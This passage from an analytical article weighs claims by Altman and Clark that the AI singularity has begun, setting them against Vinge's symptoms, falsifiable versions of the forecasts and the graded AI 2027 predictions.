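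### Declarations that it has begun

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He said that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, and that scientists reported being two or three times as productive with AI. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that this differed from an AI rewriting its own code without help.

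These observations are evidence that AI was useful and spreading, but not that anyone had crossed a horizon. If the horizon is a point of no return, Altman needed evidence that people could no longer stop or turn back, and he offered none. If it is a limit on prediction, he ignored it by predicting that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also described progress as "one smooth curve", and a smooth exponential has no point to mark a horizon.

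In his next declaration, in July 2026, Altman told the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said that he and others used to talk about this moment over lunch, but not seriously. ABC News explained the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. In the remarks it quoted, Altman gave his impression without citing a measurement or test, though he does see OpenAI's unreleased models.

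By December, Altman was saying that people were "on the eve of the singularity", this time based mainly on what he expected from the next generation of models. Stanciuc reports that Altman thought these models, with enough computing power, could invent things nobody could have invented before, from new chips to, perhaps, space elevators.

The statements of June 2025 and December 2026 are compatible, since the horizon of a black hole also comes before the singularity. The July statement conflicts with the December one, because nobody can be in the singularity in July and on the eve of it in December. Altman may have meant two different events. In the December interview, he spoke of pushing "the button on full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, as something still to come, so he may have been waiting for the singularity that would follow that step. In July he may have meant only that AI had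 begun to speed up research.

He may also have been using the word loosely for a gradual change. In 2025 he had written that the singularity "happens bit by bit", and in December he asked how people were supposed to live through it now that AI was making discoveries so quickly, as if it were already under way. This reading fits his words best. But if the change has no definite beginning, "in" and "on the eve" describe a mood rather than an event that other people could check.

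Jack Clark gave more evidence. On 17 October 2026 he told an audience of economists and officials at the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". In the text of the lecture, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines the singularity as a time when AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole, so that people struggle to keep up. He gave examples from four fields:

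- **Software:** Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.
- **Mathematics:** AI had helped to solve long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, for which there is a million-dollar prize.
- **Biology:** researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs designed largely by AI were in clinical trials.
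- **Robotics:** AI systems were increasingly able to run laboratory equipment on their own.

The mathematics also supports one of Altman's 2025 predictions, that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026. Clark's examples show that AI can do science, but his definition concerns the speed of science as a whole. He treated that speed-up as mostly still to come, telling people to expect it "in the coming years". In the newsletter's introduction he wrote of the "early stages" of the singularity, which is closer to what his evidence supports.

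Biology shows why the difference matters. Sanders reports that in September Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a new trial of rentosertib, a lung disease drug that the company created with generative AI. AI may have shortened the search for the drug, but the trial is still due to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks.

### Vinge's symptoms

Unlike most forecasters, Vinge listed what people would see if the singularity was approaching and what they would see if it was not. Most of the failures he had in mind come from his 2007 notes, which describe a future in which nobody ever learns to write software that makes full use of powerful computers. The table shows whether the main symptoms have appeared.

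| Symptom | Sign of | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation takes over higher and higher-level jobs | Approach | Yes, most clearly in programming |
| Mass technological unemployment | Approach | Not so far |
| Radical ideas quickly become commonplace | Approach | Plausible, but nobody has a good measure |
| Hardware curves level off in the early 2000s | Failure | Partly |
| Only software engineers can create software | Failure | No; AI writes most of the code at Anthropic |
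| Owners abandon huge software projects | Failure | Sometimes; Britain began dismantling a health records programme in 2011 after spending billions of pounds |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls | Failure | No; companies are spending record sums on data centres |

The hardware symptom came closest to misleading people. Around 2005, almost exactly when Vinge had said to look, the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising, and later the price of computing fell more slowly than before. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) describes a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever", in which exponential growth in hardware reaches a ceiling. But he had expected the curves to flatten because nobody could automate design, whereas clock speeds stopped rising because faster chips overheated. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead, and neural networks run well on many processors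 at once. Someone who had looked only at the curve would have concluded that the singularity was not coming, just before the hardware that made modern AI possible became common.

Evidence for the employment symptom also needs careful interpretation. ABC News reported in July 2026 that companies had attributed thousands of recent job cuts to AI. American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so thousands are too few to show up in national figures. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

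On balance, the record counts against the failure that Vinge imagined. It is weaker evidence for a singularity, because an AI industry that grew rapidly and then levelled off would show most of the same early signs. Vinge set a late date for conceding that the singularity had not happened. His 2007 notes imagine "nerds in old-folks homes" in 2040, wandering about and asking where the singularity is.

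### What would count against each version

Some versions of the singularity claim have no agreed threshold and could not be refuted by anything, as critics say, but this is not true of every version.

| Version | What would count against it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2029 (Kurzweil) | No computer passes the Turing test under the rules of his bet | End of 2029 |
| Greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 (Vinge) | People still outdo every AI at some kinds of intellectual or creative work | End of 2030 |
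| A merger of people and AI by 2045 (Kurzweil) | People still think with unaided brains | End of 2045 |
| Past the point of no return (one reading of Altman in 2025) | Governments or companies halt the development of more powerful AI and keep it halted | None |
| The singularity is here (Clark) | Science as a whole gets no faster over several years | None given |

Rennie's charge of loopholes fits the recent declarations better than it fits Kurzweil's dates. Kapor can win his bet, but the statement that people are "in the singularity" can't be refuted until someone says what would be different if they were not. Altman weakened one possible test in December when he said that "GDP may go down" while life gets much better, because AI makes things so cheap. Falling prices can lower GDP in money terms, but statisticians adjust real GDP for prices. Real GDP should therefore still rise if they measure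 the new goods properly, and the kind of economic tests that Nordhaus proposed would still apply.

The most precise version so far comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on the quantities it had predicted for 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. In July they raised their preliminary estimate to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, they calculate, the jump to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, counting from the scenario's publication, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay these dates unless AI sped up research enough to compensate.

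Their scenario was too fast, but most forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd had some stake in the result, having argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, but he found that his own numbers were also too low. By November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, was reporting that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

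This record is good evidence against dismissing the whole forecast as fantasy. Kurzweil and Vinge expected very capable AI in the 2020s when many specialists did not, and AI has since solved problems that had stumped mathematicians for generations. Their dates for human-level and superhuman AI now look considerably more likely than they did in 2020. But the record does not show that AI will keep improving itself without limit, or that people could not reverse the results.
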